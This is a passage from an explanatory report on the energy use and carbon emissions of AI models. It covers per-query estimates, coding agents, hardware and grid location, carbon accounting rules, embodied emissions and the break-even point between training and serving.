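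Measurements show a gap of about the same size. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, the Microsoft study, lists two results for Llama 3.1 70B on H100 chips. AI Energy Score, which runs one request at a time, measured 1.72 Wh per query. ML.ENERGY, a benchmark that imitates a busy commercial service, measured 0.04 Wh, about a fortieth as much. Both count only GPU energy, but their prompts differ, so batching may not explain the whole gap.

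Larger models also use more energy per response. MIT Technology Review's 2025 estimates, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, are 114 joules (0.03 Wh) per response for Llama 3.1 8B and 6,706 joules (1.9 Wh) for the 405-billion-parameter version. The larger model has 51 times as many parameters and used 59 times as much energy per response.

The energy used in decoding depends on how much memory the parameters fill, so developers can save energy by storing them less precisely. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should report the energy used per token, gives about 3.5 joules per token for a model of around 65 billion parameters stored in 16 bits each, and 1.2 joules with 4 bits. Both figures are for batches of eight on H100s, but they come from different studies that used different software.

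A model uses less energy to process a token of input than to generate a token of output, and a typed question is so short that its length hardly affects the total. Long documents add much more. Epoch AI estimates that a prompt of 10,000 tokens, about the length of a long magazine article, would raise the energy of a query to about 2.5 Wh, and that one of 100,000 tokens would raise it to almost 40 Wh. The service can store the results of processing the prompt and reuse them for follow-up questions, so it does not use that energy again with every message.

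### The claim of 3 Wh per query

For about two years, the most widely repeated estimate was that a ChatGPT query uses 3 Wh, ten times as much as a Google search. The estimate began in February 2023, when John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times more than a keyword search. The Reuters story, which VOA republished, was about the financial cost of adding AI to Google Search, and Hennessy expected that cost to fall quickly.

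In October 2023, *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (de Vries, 2023) treated the ratio of costs as a ratio of energy and multiplied it by 0.3 Wh per search to get 3 Wh. The 0.3 Wh came from a blog post by Google (2009) rebutting a claim that a search takes half the energy of boiling a kettle, and it included work done before the search, such as building the index. The 3 Wh figure therefore combined a remark about costs, from someone with no connection to OpenAI, with a 14-year-old figure for a different product.

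De Vries also reached a similar figure from an estimate of ChatGPT's servers. The research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated that ChatGPT needed 3,617 servers, each with eight A100 chips. At 6.5 kW per server around the clock, they would use 564 MWh a day. Spread over an estimated 195 million daily requests, that is 2.9 Wh per request, which de Vries called an upper limit. The match gives 3 Wh less support than it seems to, because the second calculation had its own problems. According to Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis had assumed 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output per query, whereas responses in a large set of real chats averaged fewer than 270 tokens. The calculation also assumed that the servers always ran at full power.

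The estimate may still have been reasonable for its time. Google reports that the energy used by its median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, to 0.24 Wh, which implies about 8 Wh in May 2024. This is weak evidence about ChatGPT in 2023, but it shows how quickly a figure for a chatbot can go out of date.

Journalists kept using the old 3 Wh estimate. In a sample of 100 news articles from April 2025, Luccioni and colleagues found that 53% repeated it or the comparison with a search. Three-quarters of the articles gave an energy estimate for a ChatGPT query without mentioning any uncertainty or citing a source, and only 5% explicitly urged caution or called for transparency.

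Current figures for the energy used by an ordinary prompt are close to Google's 2009 figure for a search. A search probably uses less energy today than it did in 2009, but Google has not published a newer figure, so the current ratio between the two is unknown.

### Figures for an ordinary prompt

Four estimates from 2025 lie between 0.24 and 0.34 Wh, although they do not measure the same thing.

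| Source | Wh | Models and queries | Kind of average | Equipment included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.24 | Text prompts in Gemini Apps, all models | Median, calculated by model | Chips, rest of the server, idle machines, cooling and other overhead |
| OpenAI | 0.34 | ChatGPT queries, models not named | "Average" | Not stated |
| Epoch AI | 0.3 | GPT-4o, 500-token answer | One assumed typical case | Whole server, cooling and other overhead |
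| Microsoft study | 0.31 | Three open models above 200 billion parameters | Median of simulated queries | Whole server, cooling and other overhead |

Only Google measured a commercial service and explained how, in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers identified every model behind the Gemini app, including small ones that sort and route prompts. They recorded the power drawn by the machines assigned to those models, added up the energy over a day or longer, and divided the total by the number of prompts. They left out training, users' own devices and the networks outside Google's data centres.

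Their "median" is unusual. They calculated each model's average energy per prompt, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and found the model that served the middle prompt in that order. The published figure of 0.24 Wh, for May 2025, is that model's average. A one-line question and a long essay request are therefore assigned the same energy if the same model answers both.

OpenAI's figure comes from a single sentence in a June 2025 blog post by its chief executive, Sam Altman. Mytton, in *ChatGPT energy usage is 0.34 Wh per query*, welcomed it as "a real number" but noted that Altman did not say which models it covered, how long the answers were or what equipment he had counted. Elsworth and colleagues conclude that nobody can properly compare the figure with other estimates.

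Epoch AI had to guess the size of GPT-4o, but it published every assumption:

- Writing 500 tokens with 100 billion active parameters takes 500 × 2 × 100 billion = 10¹⁴ operations.
- An H100 could do this in about 0.1 seconds at its 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations a second. At 10% of the peak, a rough figure for inference, it takes about one second.
- With its share of the server and the building, each chip can draw 1,500 W. At 70% of that, one second takes 1,050 joules, or about 0.3 Wh.

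Epoch AI chose high values for the number of parameters and the length of the answer, so many queries probably use less energy than it estimated. Other assumptions could give estimates from 0.1 to 4 Wh per query.

The Microsoft study starts from how many tokens a fully loaded server produces per second in Nvidia's benchmarks:

Energy per query (Wh) = PUE × server power (kW) × output tokens ÷ (tokens per second × 3.6)

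For example, a server that draws 7.1 kW and generates 1,800 tokens a second across all its users needs 0.39 Wh for a 300-token answer at a PUE of 1.2. The study's median for Llama 3.1 405B is also 0.39 Wh. ML.ENERGY measured 0.21 Wh for the GPUs alone, so the estimate is plausible, since it also includes the rest of the server and the cooling.

The four figures agree closely partly by luck, since they differ so much in what they cover. Ostrovsky's newer estimate, about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, is higher because it covers more, including a share of the energy used to develop the model.

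### Chips alone and the whole system

Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a narrower figure, like those in most benchmarks, to show how much the system boundary matters. It counts only the energy used by the AI chips, and only in the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt. This figure is 0.10 Wh, less than half the full one.

| Component | Most efficient tenth of data centres (Wh) | All data centres (Wh) |
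|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.17 | 0.24 |

The gap between 0.10 and 0.24 Wh has two causes. Measuring the chips across all of Google's data centres, rather than only the best ones, adds 0.04 Wh, and counting the other components adds 0.10 Wh. Across all the data centres, the full figure is about 1.7 times the figure for the chips alone.

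That factor may be too low for other companies. Idle machines account for only about a tenth of Google's figure, but the idle share would be about half at the utilisation rate Smith and colleagues assumed for American inference servers. Google moves models between machines as demand changes and has enough traffic to keep most of the machines busy. A smaller service running the same model could use considerably more energy per answer.

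### Objections to the company figures

The most important criticism of Google's figure is that a median doesn't show the heaviest use. Elsworth and colleagues acknowledge that a small share of prompts use disproportionate energy, either because the answers are long or because the model serving them is often idle. They chose the median because, they argue, these extreme cases would make the mean unrepresentative of a typical user. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, calls the choice pragmatic but would like Google to publish percentiles and energy per token as well.

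The median is useful for estimating the energy an ordinary query takes, but estimating the total from the number of queries requires the mean. In the Microsoft study's simulation, the median query used 0.31 Wh, yet serving a billion queries took 0.7 GWh, or 0.7 Wh each. Long answers raised the mean, and the total also included spare machines and networking. When a tenth of the queries were long reasoning tasks, the total rose to 1.7 GWh, although such a change would barely affect the median.

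Another objection is that the 0.24 Wh figure covers only text and excludes images, video and training, as Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) pointed out. Savannah Goodman, who leads Google's advanced energy labs, replied that there was little consensus on how to measure even text generation, and that people had asked about text most consistently. This explains why Google started with text, but the figure still doesn't measure Gemini's other uses.

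The French developer Mistral reports 1.14 g of CO2e for a 400-token answer but gives no energy figure, as Hugging Face's *What kind of environmental impacts are AI companies disclosing?* notes. Readers can't calculate the energy from the emissions without knowing the carbon intensity of the electricity.

### Reasoning, images and video

Each token of a model's reasoning takes energy, even if the user never sees it. The Microsoft study estimates a median of 3.91 Wh for queries with about 5,000 output tokens, 13 times its figure for ordinary ones. A quarter of these long queries used more than 7 Wh. The estimates are probably too low for the longest answers, because they are based on a constant server speed beyond 4,000 tokens, when the growing cache slows the server down.

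ML.ENERGY has measured such answers directly and found that DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, used a median of 7.45 Wh per answer on Nvidia's newer B200 chips, with an average length of 11,287 tokens. The Microsoft researchers calculate that the same answer would take 20.9 Wh on H100s.

Some reasoning models generate fewer tokens than this. In an informal test in early 2025, Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini generated only about 2.5 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. A claim about the energy used by "a reasoning query" is therefore hard to interpret without a token count.

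Generating a video takes far more energy than generating an image, which takes 0.19 to 1.64 Wh on the AI Energy Score leaderboard, because the model has to produce many frames that fit together. In 2025, MIT Technology Review reported that a five-second clip from the open model CogVideoX took about 3.4 million joules, or roughly 940 Wh, about as much as 3,900 median Gemini prompts. This figure covers only one model, and the companies behind the most popular video services have not published comparable figures.

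### Coding agents

A coding agent plans a change, edits files, runs the program, reads the results and tries again. Each step is a separate call to the model, and the input to each call contains everything accumulated so far, including the instructions, files and earlier results. The service can take most of this input from a cache, which uses less energy than processing it again.

The most detailed public account of one person's use is Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, a repost of an August 2026 article by the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather for The Climate Brink. Hausfather analysed eight weeks of logs from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He typed 1,138 prompts, which led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of the tokens were earlier material that the model reread from the cache, and only 0.4% were output.

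The logs record tokens but not energy, and Anthropic publishes no energy figures, so Hausfather applied three published methods for converting tokens into energy. His central estimate is 170 kWh, or about 150 Wh per prompt, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh. Much of the uncertainty comes from cached tokens. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price for them, so he assumed they use a tenth of the energy, and also tested values from 1% to 25%.

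Even counting tokens is error-prone. Claude Code writes several lines to its log for each response and repeats the full token count on every line, so adding them up gives a total 2.2 times too high. Fast Company Middle East made a larger error when it reported the result as 150 kilowatt-hours per prompt instead of 150 watt-hours. It also called the figure the median, when it is the mean.

Other users' sessions are much smaller. Simon Couch estimated 41 Wh for a median Claude Code session with 24 calls and 592,000 tokens. Hausfather's median session used about 600 Wh for around ten million tokens, so both come to 60 or 70 Wh per million tokens. This agreement is weaker evidence because one of Hausfather's three methods uses Couch's conversion factors. Hausfather also cites an estimate by the writer Andy Masley of 459 Wh for a session of only 100,000 tokens, which is more than 60 times as much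 per token. One possible explanation is that Masley's token count leaves out the repeated reading.

Hausfather's average prompt used about 600 times as much energy as the median Gemini prompt. Sustainable AI Group estimates that a typical agent session uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session with the same model, and that a heavy agent session uses more than 100 times as much. Hausfather's ratio instead compares a heavy user of large models with a single ordinary prompt to a different company's chatbot. The ratio of 27 is therefore the better guide to how energy use changes when someone gives the same model a typical agent's work. The ratio of 600 shows how far an intensive user can be from the published average.

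### One chat and one agent session by the same method

Epoch AI's assumptions for GPT-4o allow a comparison of input and output tokens on the same model and hardware. It estimates 0.3 Wh for 500 output tokens, or 0.6 Wh per 1,000. Its estimate with a 10,000-token prompt is 2.2 Wh higher, or 0.22 Wh per 1,000 tokens of new input. Cached tokens, at a tenth of that, take 0.022 Wh per 1,000.

The chat in the table has a 100-token question and a 300-token answer. The agent session has Couch's 592,000 tokens, split in the same proportions as Hausfather's.

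| Kind of token | Wh per 1,000 | Chat: tokens | Chat: Wh | Agent: tokens | Agent: Wh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 0.22 | 100 | 0.02 | 21,300 | 4.7 |
| Cached input | 0.022 | 0 | 0 | 568,300 | 12.5 |
| Output | 0.6 | 300 | 0.18 | 2,400 | 1.4 |
| Total | | 400 | 0.20 | 592,000 | 18.6 |

The agent session uses about 90 times as much energy as the chat. If cached tokens took 1% of the energy of new ones, the session would use about 7 Wh, and if they took 25%, it would use about 37 Wh. Couch's figure of 41 Wh is slightly above the higher figure. For Hausfather's average prompt, with 2.8 million tokens, the same rates give about 88 Wh, which is within his range.

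Writing the answer accounts for about 90% of the chat's energy but only 8% of the agent's, so output length is a good guide to a chat's energy but a poor guide to an agent's. The Microsoft study suggests estimating an agent's energy from its total output tokens, without counting the overhead of managing long contexts. At the rates in the table, this method would miss more than 90% of the session's energy.

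### What is measured and what is inferred

Anyone with suitable hardware can measure how much energy an open model uses. For closed models, outsiders rely on the companies' figures or estimate energy use from what they can observe.

| Use | Wh | Model | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B answer | 0.04 | Open | Measured, GPUs only |
| Llama 3.1 405B answer | 0.21 | Open | Measured, GPUs only |
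| DeepSeek-R1 long answer | 7.45 | Open | Measured, GPUs only (B200) |
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 | Closed | Measured by Google, whole system |
| Average ChatGPT query | 0.34 | Closed | Stated by Altman, no method given |
| GPT-4o query | 0.3 | Closed | Inferred from assumed size and answer length |
| Couch's median agent session | 41 | Closed | Inferred from tokens |
| Hausfather's average agent prompt | 150 | Closed | Tokens counted, energy inferred |

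The broadest attempt to estimate the energy use of closed models is CLEER (Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range), the method behind Sustainable AI Group's estimates. It matches closed models to open ones using more than 2,400 tests, which covered models of 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters and varied the hardware and batch size. This is better than assuming a single size for a closed model, but two models that run at the same speed can still differ in energy use.

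Sustainable AI Group calibrates CLEER against the companies' disclosures, including Google's figure for chip energy, so CLEER is also not an independent check on them. It covers about the same energy uses as Google's estimate, including idle capacity and cooling, but the group's dashboard assumes a PUE of 1.45 by default. Google's PUE is 1.09, so that default alone makes an estimate a third higher than it would be with Google's PUE.

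Many easier methods infer energy use from prices, as one of Hausfather's three does. Price is an imperfect guide, because in about one in five of CLEER's comparisons between two models, the cheaper model had the higher estimated energy use.

Sustainable AI Group also found no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its energy use. This can be consistent with the 33-fold fall that Google reported in one year, because CLEER gives every model the same number of tokens to process, whereas Google's figure covers a whole product over time. According to Elsworth and colleagues, changes to the models accounted for a 23-fold reduction and busier machines for a further factor of 1.4. The changes include smaller models, such as Gemini Flash, that Google trains to imitate its larger ones. The energy used by an ordinary prompt can therefore fall steeply even if each new top model uses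 as much energy per token as the last.

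## How much do hardware, location and accounting change the figure for the same model?

For one translation model, better chips in a more efficient building cut training energy to one-eighth. The carbon footprint of that more efficient run was 19 kg, 3.2 kg or zero, depending on how Google counted the clean electricity it had bought.

### Chip, building and electricity

Patterson and colleagues' 2021 example starts with the large Transformer, one of the models in the five-car study, training on eight P100 GPUs in an average American data centre. It ends with the Evolved Transformer, which translates equally well, training on Google's TPU v2 chips in Iowa. Emissions fall 57-fold. The table shows one change at a time, and its intermediate carbon figures follow from their published inputs.

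| Change | Energy (kWh) | Carbon (kg CO2e) | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 316 | 136 | |
| Building: PUE of 1.11 in place of 1.59 | 221 | 95 | 1.4 |
| Chip: TPU v2 in place of P100 | 40 | 17 | 5.6 |
| Algorithm: Evolved Transformer | 30 | 13 | 1.3 |
| Grid: Iowa in place of the US average | 30 | 14 | 0.9 |
| Google's clean-energy contracts | 30 | 2.4 | 6.0 |

With the same model, emissions fall 42-fold. Moving to Iowa alone would have raised them, because the local grid emitted 0.478 kg per kWh in 2020, against a US average of 0.429. Google's contracts lowered the Iowa figure to 0.080. Without those contracts, all the changes together cut emissions only 9.5-fold.

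A chip's specifications don't reliably predict how efficiently it trains a model. Based on rated speed and power, Google's TPU v2 performs 2.6 times as many operations per unit of energy as Nvidia's P100. In training it performed 5.6 times as many, because the P100 reached about a third of its peak speed and the TPU nearly two-thirds. In the next generation, the V100 was rated 1.5 times as efficient as the TPU v3, but the TPU v3 was twice as efficient in measured training, although the two chips were running different models.

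These chips are all old now, but newer ones continue the trend. Long DeepSeek-R1 answers in ML.ENERGY's tests took about 0.66 Wh per 1,000 tokens on Nvidia's B200 chips, compared with an estimated 1.85 Wh on the older H100. Moving Wang and colleagues' BERT fine-tuning job from an RTX 8000 to an A100 cut its energy use by a similar proportion. Newer chips often draw more power, but they can still use less energy per token because they finish sooner.

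### The effect of location

BigScience, a research collaboration, trained BLOOM in France. The model is almost exactly the size of GPT-3. *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023) reports that its final training run used 433 MWh. Multiplying by the data centre's PUE of 1.2 gives about 520 MWh and 30 tonnes of CO2e. GPT-3 took 1,287 MWh and emitted an estimated 552 tonnes, which is 2.5 times as much energy as BLOOM but 18 times as much carbon. The carbon gap is larger because the French grid emitted 0.057 kg per kWh, while the GPT-3 estimate assumes the US average of 0.429.

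Two models can also rank in opposite orders on energy and carbon. Before cooling and other overhead, Meta's OPT-175B took 324 MWh to train, less than BLOOM's 433 MWh, yet it emitted 70 tonnes to BLOOM's 25. *LLaMA* (2023) applies the same US carbon intensity, 0.385 kg per kWh, to both models to remove the effect of location. BLOOM then comes to about 182 tonnes and OPT to about 137. These figures compare the two training runs more fairly, but they no longer describe what power stations emitted.

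Outsiders who have to guess the location can be far off. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) estimates 220 tonnes for BLOOM, compared with published figures of 50 to 80, and attributes the gap to its assumptions about location and electricity.

The same developer can train models on grids with very different emissions. Google trained T5 in Taiwan, where the grid emitted 0.545 kg per kWh, and GShard in North Carolina, where it emitted 0.201. Training T5 in North Carolina would have emitted about 17 tonnes instead of 47. *OLMo* (2024) reports training on one cluster in Australia, at 0.610 kg per kWh, and on LUMI, a supercomputer that runs on hydropower. It gives 3.54 tonnes for the LUMI run, based on a published figure for hydropower of 0.024 kg per kWh. The same energy would have emitted about 90 tonnes in Australia.

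Some early readers of Patterson and colleagues' paper objected that moving a job to a clean data centre merely pushes other work to a dirtier one. The researchers replied that data centres have idle capacity and room to expand, that demand for clean electricity pays for more wind and solar farms, and that training can run far from users, which is harder for a service that has to respond quickly. Their reply holds where extra demand leads to extra clean generation. On a grid with a fixed supply of hydropower, a large training run could leave other customers with more electricity from fossil fuels, and the grid's average carbon intensity would not show who caused the increase.

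### Location-based and market-based accounting

Many companies follow the GHG Protocol's standards, which cover purchased electricity under "Scope 2". As GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) explains, companies must report a location-based total, which uses the average carbon intensity of the grids where they operate. If they have contracts for particular sources of electricity, they must also report a market-based total, which reflects what they chose to buy.

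The contracts rarely involve a cable from a wind farm to a data centre. Patterson and colleagues describe how Google's work:

- Google agrees to buy a wind or solar farm's electricity at a fixed price for many years. It also receives a certificate for each MWh of clean electricity.
- It sells the electricity on the wholesale market.
- Its data centre buys ordinary electricity from the local utility.
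- Google applies the certificates to the data centre's consumption.

Under the current rules, a certificate need not come from the same time or place as the electricity use it covers. For example, a certificate for electricity generated in Montana in November can cover a MWh used in Georgia in July.

Meta reports totals for Llama 3.1 of 11,390 tonnes location-based and 0 tonnes market-based. It explains the zero by saying it has matched all its electricity use with renewable energy since 2020. Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* likewise lists 1,999 tonnes location-based and 0 tonnes market-based for two Llama 4 models. A market-based total of zero can't help anyone choose between models, because the smallest and largest Llama 3.1 models both have one even though the largest took 21 times as many GPU-hours to train.

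Google's figure of 0.03 g of CO2e for a median Gemini prompt is also market-based. Dividing it by the prompt's 0.24 Wh gives 0.10 to 0.15 kg per kWh, allowing for rounding. At the US average of 0.350 kg per kWh, generating the same energy would emit about 0.08 g.

Patterson and colleagues use a stricter method for their "net" figures, subtracting only clean electricity that Google bought on the same local grid and in the same hour. The next table shows the results of applying three rules to the large Transformer on TPUs in Iowa and to Meena, a chatbot that Google trained in Georgia.

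| Rule | Transformer, Iowa | Meena, Georgia |
|---|---|---|
| Local grid | 19 kg | 96 tonnes |
| Clean electricity matched by the hour on the same grid | 3.2 kg | 96 tonnes |
| Clean electricity matched over a year, from anywhere | 0 | 0 |

Hourly matching removes most of the emissions in Iowa, where Google had bought a lot of local wind power, but makes no difference in Georgia. Yearly matching gives zero emissions in both places, because since 2017 Google has bought enough renewable energy to cover its annual use.

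### The case for each rule

Under the location-based rule, the figure depends on the grid that supplied the power, so a company can't lower it by buying certificates. A company can lower it by building data centres where electricity is clean, but gets hardly any credit for paying for a new wind farm, because the whole grid shares the improvement.

Market-based accounting gives a company credit for the renewable electricity it buys. Long-term contracts guarantee a wind farm's income, which makes the farm easier to finance. According to Patterson and colleagues, Google's contracts had led to more than $7 billion of investment in new renewable projects by September 2019. But a company can also buy certificates from a plant that would have run anyway, which lowers the company's reported emissions without changing what any power station emits.

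The location-based total is therefore better for comparing training runs or estimating their physical emissions. The market-based total is more informative about a company's purchasing, but only if readers know what the company bought.

The GHG Protocol has proposed stricter rules for market-based claims. Large organisations would have to match their electricity use with clean generation hour by hour, from plants that could plausibly deliver power to them. Smaller organisations could still match their use over a whole year, and a clause would protect existing long-term contracts.

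A consultation that ended in January 2026 drew nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries. Support for hourly matching was low, particularly among companies and industry groups, while academics and non-governmental organisations were split. Many opponents argued that stricter rules would discourage companies from buying clean energy at all. Supporters thought matching by time and place would help ensure that companies' money pays for new clean capacity. Companies, industry groups and consultants made up 62% of respondents, so the result mostly reflects the views of organisations that would have to apply the rules or advise on them.

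In July 2026, the GHG Protocol's standards board asked for further work on several market-based approaches and left hourly matching undecided. Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) reported plans for a second consultation later in the year and a new standard in 2027. Until then, companies can keep reporting zero based on yearly matching. Meta does not publish when and where its clean electricity was generated, so its total for Llama 3.1 under hourly matching could be anywhere from 0 to 11,390 tonnes.

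The Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for corporate climate targets, is also adding to the pressure for hourly data. Its new rules will require major energy users to disclose how closely their consumption matches renewable generation hour by hour, according to Wright (2026) in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*.

### Emissions from making the equipment

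Embodied emissions come from manufacturing and disposing of equipment. A chip does thousands of jobs in its lifetime, so analysts usually divide its embodied emissions by the hours it works:

Embodied emissions per hour = manufacturing emissions ÷ (years of service × 8,760 × share of time in use)

For BLOOM, Luccioni and colleagues assumed that manufacturing emitted 2,500 kg of CO2e for each server and 150 kg for each of its eight GPUs. Nvidia had not published figures for its GPUs, so the 150 kg is an estimate of the minimum made outside the company. Assuming the servers last six years and are in use 85% of the time, the training run's share came to 11.2 tonnes. A three-year life would double that to 22.4 tonnes, and a ten-year life would lower it to 6.7 tonnes.

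| Source of BLOOM's emissions | Tonnes of CO2e | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic power | 24.7 | 49% |
| Idle power | 14.6 | 29% |
| Manufacture | 11.2 | 22% |
| Total | 50.5 | 100% |

Idle power here includes the network, storage and cooling, and dynamic power is what the computation adds. The researchers separated the two by measuring the cluster in three states. With the servers off, the network, storage and cooling drew 27 kW. Turning the servers on but leaving them idle added 64 kW, and training added another 109 kW.

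The figure for dynamic power is probably too high. It assumes that every GPU drew its rated maximum of 400 W, which already includes what the chip draws when idle, so the table counts some power twice. At the measured 109 kW, the 118 days of training would use about 309 MWh and emit about 18 tonnes, instead of 433 MWh and 24.7 tonnes. Dynamic and idle power together would then account for about 32 tonnes instead of 39, and manufacture would account for 26% of the total.

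Léobet and colleagues counted more equipment in their assessment of Lucie 7B, which ran on newer H100 chips at the same French supercomputing centre. They included storage, power supply and cooling, but not the building, which is more than 50 years old. Making all the equipment emitted 2,169 tonnes, and the GPUs accounted for about 11% of that. A footprint that includes only the chips can therefore leave out most of the embodied emissions.

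They spread these emissions over 10 years for the computers, 9 for storage, 25 for the power supply and 20 for cooling. The yearly total is about 418 tonnes, with 46% from manufacture (including small amounts from diesel and leaking refrigerant) and 54% from electricity. Lucie's share, 21 tonnes, includes both. They assume that the computers are used intensively for six years, then do lighter work for four. Spreading the emissions from making the computers over only the first six years would raise manufacture's share of the yearly total to 52%.

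The centre also pipes waste heat into a district heating network, supplying enough each year to heat about 1,500 new homes. Léobet and colleagues follow a convention under which this reuse does not lower the computers' carbon figure.

In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni and colleagues describe a life-cycle study of Google's TPU chips as the most comprehensive analysis of AI hardware up to that point. The study covers the manufacture of the chips and the data centre infrastructure.

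### Why clean electricity raises the embodied share

Manufacturing makes up nearly half of the French total mainly because French electricity is so low-carbon. The next table uses the same equipment and yearly electricity use (10,299 MWh) as Léobet and colleagues' assessment and changes only the carbon intensity of the electricity.

| Electricity | kg CO2e per kWh | Yearly total (tonnes) | Share from manufacture |
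|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2024 | 0.0217 | 418 | 46% |
| Upstate New York | 0.110 | 1,327 | 15% |
| US average | 0.350 | 3,799 | 5% |
| India (CO2 only) | 0.695 | 7,352 | 3% |
| Market-based zero | 0 | 194 | 100% |

On average American electricity, Lucie's training would have emitted about 190 tonnes instead of 21. Manufacturing makes up 5% of the total in that row, close to the 4% that Morrison and colleagues found for Olmo 3 in Texas. The last row shows the emissions from making the equipment, which a company leaves out if it reports zero because its electricity counts as carbon-free under market-based accounting.

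The carbon intensity of electricity also affects when it makes sense to replace old chips. Manufacturing each GPU in the French cluster, along with its share of the server, caused about 514 kg of emissions, and each GPU uses about 7,070 kWh a year, including cooling and storage. If a new chip with the same manufacturing emissions did the same work with half the energy, the savings would offset those emissions in about five months on average American electricity and in almost seven years in France.

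### A personal computer or a shared data centre?

Running a model at home avoids the data centre's cooling, but it usually takes more energy per answer because a personal computer serves one person at a time, so it can't process many users' requests together.

The table gives figures for a 300-token answer from an 8-billion-parameter model on two personal computers. It compares these figures with MIT Technology Review's estimate for a response from Llama 3.1 8B in a data centre. The power and speed of the personal computers are assumptions.

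| Hardware | Power (W) | Tokens per second | Energy per answer (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming computer | 400 | 50 | 0.67 |
| Efficient laptop | 40 | 15 | 0.22 |
| Shared data centre | | | 0.03 |

On these numbers, the laptop uses about seven times as much energy per answer as the data centre, and the gaming computer uses 22 times as much. The ranking by carbon can be different. Generating an answer on the laptop with French electricity emits about 0.005 g, half as much as generating it in the data centre with electricity from the average US grid mix.

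Data centres lose their advantage when few people use the hardware. Luccioni and colleagues ran BLOOM on 16 A100 chips in a Google data centre for about 18 days. The model handled 558 requests an hour without batching them. The server, including the chips, used 914 kWh, or about 4 Wh per request. Around three-quarters of this went on keeping the model loaded and ready. BLOOM is 22 times the size of an 8-billion-parameter model, so the figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table. However, a small company that rents a server for its own chatbot could waste energy in the same way.

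Sharing hardware also reduces the embodied emissions per hour of use. If making a GPU emits 150 kg and the GPU works 85% of the time for six years, each hour of use accounts for about 3.4 g. If someone buys a similar card only to run AI models and uses it for an hour a day over the same six years, each hour accounts for about 68 g. Running a model on a laptop someone already owns adds little or nothing to manufacturing emissions unless it wears out the laptop sooner.

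People who move from a chatbot to their own computer usually also change the model, because the largest models do not fit on a laptop. The laptop's 0.22 Wh is about the same as Google's 0.24 Wh for a median Gemini prompt, but the laptop's 8-billion-parameter model may not be able to do the same work.

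## When does serving a model use more energy than training it did?

A heavily used model can pass its own training energy within months of release, while a model with few users may never get there. The number of uses at which the two are equal is the break-even point:

Break-even uses = training energy ÷ energy per use

Doubling the training energy doubles the break-even point, and doubling the energy per use halves it.

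### The BLOOMz figures

In their 88-model comparison, Luccioni and colleagues calculated the break-even point for four sizes of BLOOMz. They added each model's fine-tuning energy to its pretraining energy and divided the sum by the average energy of one query.

| Model | Training, including fine-tuning (kWh) | Energy per query (Wh) | Queries to break even (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMz-560M | 11,048 | 0.054 | 205 |
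| BLOOMz-1B | 18,133 | 0.062 | 292 |
| BLOOMz-3B | 28,876 | 0.073 | 396 |
| BLOOMz-7B | 59,257 | 0.10 | 593 |

At 0.0001 kWh per query, the largest model would use 59,257 kWh after about 593 million queries. That is about 980 queries for each of its roughly 606,000 downloads, though nobody knows how often people ran it.

Unlike typical chatbot queries, the test queries got very short answers, with BLOOMz-7B averaging between 1 and 12 tokens depending on the dataset. Longer answers would use more energy, so serving would reach the break-even point after fewer queries. However, unbatched queries and idle GPUs made the test's energy use per query higher than it would be on a busy service. The training energy estimate is probably too high as well, because it assumes that the chips ran at their rated power.

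Some of these errors raise the break-even point and others lower it. MIT Technology Review estimates that Llama 3.1 8B, which is similar in size to BLOOMz-7B, uses 0.03 Wh per response in a data centre. At that rate, BLOOMz-7B's break-even point would move to about 2 billion queries.

Luccioni and colleagues conclude from the table that the break-even point rises with model size. It does for BLOOMz, because the largest model took over five times as much energy to train as the smallest but only about twice as much per query. Llama 3.1 shows the opposite pattern. Epoch AI's method for converting GPU-hours to energy gives about 1.9 GWh for training the 8-billion-parameter model and 39 GWh for the 405-billion one. At MIT Technology Review's figures of 0.03 and 1.9 Wh per response, the small model breaks even after roughly 60 billion responses and the large one after roughly 20 billion.

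The BLOOMz figures also can't establish when using ChatGPT had taken more energy than training it. Luccioni and colleagues cite an estimate of 10 million daily users at ChatGPT's peak and suggest that, with one query each, use would overtake training in a few weeks or months. At that rate, BLOOMz-7B would take 59 days. But training GPT-3 took 1,287 MWh, about 22 times as much as BLOOMz-7B. With the same number of daily queries, GPT-3 would take three and a half years at 0.1 Wh per query, or 43 days at the old estimate of 3 Wh. "Weeks or months" may have been right for ChatGPT, but only if its queries used far more energy than BLOOMz's.

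Carbon and energy can have different break-even points when a model is trained and used on different grids. BLOOM's developers trained it on French electricity, which emitted 0.057 kg of CO2e per kWh. If people ran BLOOMz-7B on average American electricity, at 0.350 kg per kWh, its emissions from use would match those from training after about 97 million queries, compared with 593 million for energy.

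### Counting tokens instead of queries

A break-even point in tokens depends much less on how long the answers are. Inference takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. Training takes about six, because it also has to pass an error signal back through the model and work out how to adjust the parameters:

Training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Inference operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens processed

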